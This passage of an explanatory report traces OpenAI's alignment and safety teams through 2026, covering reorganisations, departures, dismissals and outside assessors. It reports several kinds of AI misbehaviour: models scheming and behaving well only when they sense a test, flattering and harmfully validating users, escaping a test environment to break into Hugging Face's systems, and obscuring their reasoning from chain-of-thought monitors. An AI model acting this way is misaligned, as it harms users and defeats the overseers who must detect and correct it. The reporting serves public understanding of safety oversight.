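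There are reasons to discount these large drops. On a separate set of prompts that looked more like ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warned against comparing the two results directly because it had measured them differently, and said it did not fully understand why the second drop was smaller.

The other reason is that the trained models had become better at noticing when someone was testing them. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they added them. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they think they are being tested. It also acknowledged that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it. The researchers tried to tell them apart by reading the chain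 of thought, which works only while models write their reasoning in a form that people can read and trust.

### What OpenAI said the alignment team was for

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the reasoning behind this kind of work. The company once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, but now sees it as one point in a series of gradually more useful systems. If that is right, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and releasing models helps safety. The company also wanted safety methods that improve as models become more capable, such as using o1's reasoning to improve its alignment. It believed this could extend to superintelligence but wrote that this was "not yet proven".

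The document is undated, but it appears to be the one that Miles Brundage, the former head of AGI Readiness, criticized in March 2025. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported his complaint that OpenAI was "rewriting history" about GPT-2, a 2019 model. In the document, OpenAI cites its initial decision to hold GPT-2 back as an example of the older way of thinking, which treated models "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power". The dispute matters because a company that sees its past caution as a mistake will find it harder to be cautious again.

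In its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment*, OpenAI gives the team two aims, to develop alignment techniques that improve as capabilities grow and to develop ways for people to express what they want and supervise AI even in very complex situations. The second is recognisably the problem Superalignment worked on, and the listed duties include research on scalable oversight, meaning supervision that keeps working as systems become more capable than their supervisors. But the team was also to concentrate on "risks that we can quantify", which fits poorly with another listed duty, working on qualities that are "subjective, context-dependent, and hard to measure". OpenAI did not renew the 20% pledge in either document.

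The advertisement may also explain a confusion about Achiam's team. In it, OpenAI describes the alignment team's purpose as keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Panda described mission alignment in almost the same way in February 2026.

### Flattery, and the people who shaped ChatGPT's conduct

Two other groups did much of the work that users would recognise as alignment. Joanne Jang, who had started the Model Spec with Schulman, led the model behavior team, which shaped the personality of OpenAI's models. Andrea Vallone built and led the model policy team, which worked on how models should behave in difficult cases, including conversations with people in distress.

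In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The failures included validating users with mental health struggles in harmful ways, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil on Codex, GPT-5, sycophancy postmortem* (2025), a summary of an interview with the company's product chief. OpenAI withdrew the update and built tests for the problem.

Flattery is a basic alignment failure. People tend to like being agreed with, so a model trained to win their approval can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong. Four months before releasing the update, OpenAI wrote in its safety report on o1 that training models to prioritise user satisfaction might make them "overly agreeable".

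The episode could count as a success under OpenAI's own theory of safety, because the company released a model, found a fault, withdrew the model and built better tests. The harm fell on its many users, some of whom were unwell. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* cites company data from later that year showing that more than a million people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide.

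Jang also wrote publicly about people's attachment to chatbots. TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* describes an essay in which she favoured models that seem helpful and kind without seeming sentient. The article objected that people already felt intimate with AI, however carefully its makers had thought about it.

In August 2025, OpenAI moved the model behavior staff under Max Schwarzer, the head of post-training, and Jang left to start a new team, according to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*. Schulman had previously led post-training, so model behavior work returned to roughly the part of the company where the Model Spec had begun.

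Vallone told colleagues that autumn that she would leave at the end of the year. She had spent three years at OpenAI and was a co-author, with Glaese, of the deliberative alignment paper. Field (2026), in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*, reported in January that she had joined Anthropic's alignment team, under Leike. Vallone described her last year at OpenAI as research on "a question with almost no established precedents", namely how a model should respond to emotional over-reliance or early signs of mental distress. She had led OpenAI's work on this problem and left within a year of the GPT-4o episode. In the posts Field quotes, she gave the research as her reason for moving and did not criticise OpenAI.

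There is an argument for putting model behavior inside post-training, because a model's personality largely comes from its training, and a team that can only comment on the finished product may be too late to change much. OpenAI made a broader version of this argument when it wrote that it wanted to learn how to optimise safety and capability "under a unified objective". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, from August 2026, also acknowledges a case for having safety staff work beside the people who build the models, but raises the question of who can then push back.

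A 2026 job advertisement for personality work in post-training makes the worry more concrete. OpenAI wanted someone to study which behaviours create "trust, satisfaction, continued use, and successful outcomes". An alignment researcher would also want trust and successful outcomes, but a flattering model could do very well on satisfaction and continued use, at least for a while. The advertisement doesn't show how OpenAI weighs these signals in training, and OpenAI also asks in it for help from human experts, which might correct for some of this. Still, after April 2025, it is a little surprising that the list includes "continued use" without a warning.

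Jang and Schwarzer, the managers involved in the 2025 move, had both left by July 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. Glaese stayed, and that month OpenAI put its safety teams under her as well.

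## The merger of safety and research in July 2026 and the months after

Maxwell Zeff of WIRED reported on July 10, 2026 that Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was leaving OpenAI. Heidecke joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over Safety Systems from Weng in 2024. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems under her.

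Zeff does not say whom Glaese reports to. The newsletter post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* says she reports to Chen, which is consistent with Chen having announced her new job. It is less clear whom Heidecke reported to. If it was Altman, the head of Safety Systems no longer reports directly to the chief executive, but if it was already someone in research, less changed than the headlines suggested.

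Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that Preparedness still had its own head at the time of the merger. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, held that post, but it changed within weeks of the merger.

| Work | Before July 2026 | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Glaese; superior not clear | Glaese, reporting to Chen |
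| Safety Systems | Heidecke; superior not clear | Jain (interim), reporting to Glaese |
| Preparedness | Scandinaro; superior not clear | From August, separate leaders for each subject, reporting to Jain |

The July 2026 merger appears to be the first time OpenAI put its safety organisation under a research lead. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it the second time in less than two years but names no earlier case, and neither of two earlier reorganisations fits that description well. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment into research in May 2024, but that was 26 months earlier, and Superalignment was a research team while Safety Systems stayed separate. In August 2025, OpenAI moved its model behavior staff to post-training, but that involved only one group.

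### Chen's reasons, and the objection

Chen explained the merger in his memo, writing that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had become much shorter. He told WIRED that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The same argument applies to putting the model behavior staff inside post-training, and Glaese's work on deliberative alignment supports it.

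Critics cited by TNW replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Chen is responsible for producing new models, so if Glaese wants to hold one back, she has to persuade him to disrupt his own schedule. Chen's memo somewhat strengthens this worry, because in the passages WIRED quotes he treats the faster releases as something safety work must adapt to and doesn't raise the possibility of slowing them down.

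Chen and his critics disagree partly because they want different things. He wants safety staff involved early, and they want someone who can refuse a launch at the end. A company could do both by putting safety researchers in the training teams and letting a separate officer refuse launches. OpenAI has explained how the merger helps involve safety staff early, but it has not said publicly who can overrule Glaese or whether she can appeal.

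The best evidence would be a record of each time Glaese or Jain asked for a delay that Chen or Altman did not want, and of what happened next. It would also help to know whether OpenAI now finds serious faults earlier in training than it did under Heidecke. Neither is public, so outsiders have to judge from the launches.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the week of the merger, although it said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. The decision to launch was almost certainly made too early to count for or against the new structure. In early August the company slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what it called a critical threshold, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). In late September it scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns,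 according to Smith's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026), published on the conservative site RedState.

OpenAI stopped or slowed two models within three months of the merger, which is evidence against the view that it no longer could. But nobody outside the company knows who made either decision, or whether Glaese had to fight for it. Both decisions also came when regulators, legislators and reporters were watching the company unusually closely. A safety lead may find it much harder to win an argument a year later than in those months.

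### The summer's incident and the dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI came under scrutiny because it disclosed in July that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's openly shared AI software. Glaese had just taken charge of the safety teams. According to Axios, WIRED reported in August that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. The Financial Times found that staff were frustrated by the repeated reshuffles.

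One of Axios' sources described the summer's departures as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. The source was anonymous and was talking about all the departures, including those of the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, so the remark is weak evidence about Heidecke. Sandhini Agarwal, who had also led safety teams, left in July too.

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling TNW and Engadget, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Engadget wrote in an update to *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*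 (2026) that it understood the only change to be Scandinaro's departure as head.

The newspaper and the company broadly agree that different people are responsible for different dangers, but they disagree about whether a team still exists. OpenAI's version is plausible if the same people still work together under Jain, but the company did not say that anyone had replaced Scandinaro. He had held the job for about five months and stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

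TNW makes a fair case for the change. A central risk team can become a place where warnings get filed and forgotten, and specialists who sit with the engineers may get things fixed sooner. The drawback is that nobody below Jain has to look at all the dangers together, which matters most when they overlap, as when a model that is good at hacking also pursues goals nobody gave it. The change also leaves one person, whom OpenAI had appointed on an interim basis, in charge of both Safety Systems and the tests for catastrophic risk.

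### Pachocki states the company's position

The fullest statement of OpenAI's thinking on alignment after the merger is *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6 by the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). He distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment means that an AI tries to do the task it has been given. Value alignment means that it holds to general principles, such as honesty, even when its instructions conflict or the situation is new. He considers value alignment more important in the long run, and he thinks the main difficulty is generalization, because a model has to apply the values it learned in training to situations very different from those it was trained on.

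He describes two ways of training for this and sees weaknesses in both. In the first, another AI usually scores the model's actions against a written specification during reinforcement learning. This works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. In the Hugging Face incident, he writes, the agents kept to one limit they had learned and ignored the spirit of others. The second method teaches good conduct through the text a model is first trained on. That conduct can break down during later training on very hard goals, when the model learns to twist its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever gets the result.

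Since neither method is dependable, OpenAI relies heavily on checking, which it has mainly done by reading the model's chain of thought. If the company rewards only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. OpenAI and Apollo had depended on the same check in their 2025 study of scheming.

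Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". He says OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and wants safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. But he says OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He admits that this may not be what the field as a whole should do. Schulman took a similar position in 2024.

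Pachocki's first priority is to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment, which is close to what Leike and Sutskever proposed for Superalignment in 2023. Their plan came with a deadline and a promised share of computing power, and Pachocki offers neither. He also doesn't say who at OpenAI would decide to hold back scaling.

In a companion post, OpenAI said that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI figures showing that more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once.

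OpenAI made more concrete commitments on September 28 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case, also used in aviation and nuclear power, is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration. Even so, the guidelines move the safety check earlier than a launch review, and Chen had said the merger was meant to do that. In November, OpenAI also introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to the list of publications on its *Safety* page.

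### Three dismissals in October

Three days after OpenAI published those guidelines, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Jasmine Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, both researchers, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

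OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its policies. It did not disclose the specifics or connect the dismissals with METR or the incident.

The three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He said that after a meeting with the "head of safety", whom he didn't name, a guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed it, although she asked it to when she no longer needed the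 access.

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies with oversight of safety, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking to The Information concerns about monitoring the Astra models, the subject of an article it had published on September 1. They also argued that OpenAI had punished conduct it had treated as normal a month earlier, so their former colleagues no longer knew what was allowed. They feared the company would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access.

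Outsiders can't tell who is right about the alleged misconduct. OpenAI has made serious accusations without publishing evidence, though employers often have legal reasons for silence. The three have an interest in being believed, but they have at least given details that OpenAI could contradict. Both sides could be partly right, since staff can break a rule on handling information and the punishment can still frighten everyone else.

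Pachocki had already published the general worry about monitoring himself on September 6, and Korbak had been working on why the Astra models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. But The Information's article was also about a secret technique behind the model, which OpenAI could reasonably want to protect.

The dismissals matter to the argument over the merger because safety staff need to be able to disagree with the people above them. The three had addressed their letter to the oversight bodies, not to any executive in the new reporting line. If employees think they can lose their jobs over contact with an auditor, fewer warnings will reach Glaese, whoever she reports to.

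### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned the same week and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach is bound to fail from time to time, and that the failures get larger as the systems become more capable.

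Robinson called the culture "broken" and said that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted OpenAI to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. But he described the staff as smart and hard-working, in a passage quoted by Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI answered that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch, which covered the resignation, reported no link between it and the three dismissals.

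Robinson was giving his opinion of the culture, but few people were better placed to see how launches went. Most of what he saw came before Glaese took over, so it isn't a judgement on her. Chen and Robinson both describe a company releasing models faster and faster. Chen reorganised the safety teams to keep up, while Robinson thought the pace itself was the problem. This suggests a limit to the merger, since changing reporting lines would not slow the releases.

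His criticism also challenges OpenAI's case for gradual releases, which depends on mistakes staying small and someone noticing them. TNW reports that the breakout behind the Hugging Face attack went on for months before anyone caught it.

### The outside assessors

On September 12 Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside neural networks. One fear in the October letter was that OpenAI would end its collaboration with METR, but it did not. The fear of restricted access proved more justified.

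Apollo has the broadest assignment in some respects. It is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its role looked a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

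Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests and reading models' unedited chains of thought. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

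Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz was glad the pilots were happening with credible partners, but agreed that they fell short of Altman's promise.

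The pilots are restricted, but they put people inside OpenAI who don't work for Glaese or Chen, which the merger could not do. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take complaints there directly. It will also publish a list of the requests OpenAI refused. That list would be some of the first hard evidence of how the new leadership handles people it can't overrule, though the pilot will not finish until January 2027 at the earliest.

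### Who holds the posts in December 2026

As far as public information shows, Glaese remains the senior person responsible for alignment. It is less clear whether Jain's role is still interim. TNW reported in July that OpenAI was looking for a permanent head of Safety Systems, but in August the company called Jain "our head of safety" without the word "interim". The omission could reflect a promotion or just a spokesperson's shorthand. Nobody appears to have succeeded Achiam as chief futurist or Scandinaro as head of Preparedness.

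| Responsibility | Holder | Latest public confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Chief scientist | Jakub Pachocki | September 2026 |
| Chief research officer | Mark Chen | October 2026 |
| Vice president of research and safety; head of alignment | Mia Glaese | July 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Saachi Jain, appointed as interim head | August 2026 |
| Preparedness | No single head known; unnamed subject leaders under Jain | August 2026 |
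| Implications of self-improving AI | Dylan Scandinaro | August 2026 |
| Frontier assurances, including the outside assessments | Lama Ahmad | November 2026 |
| Board's Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter, chair | September 2026 |
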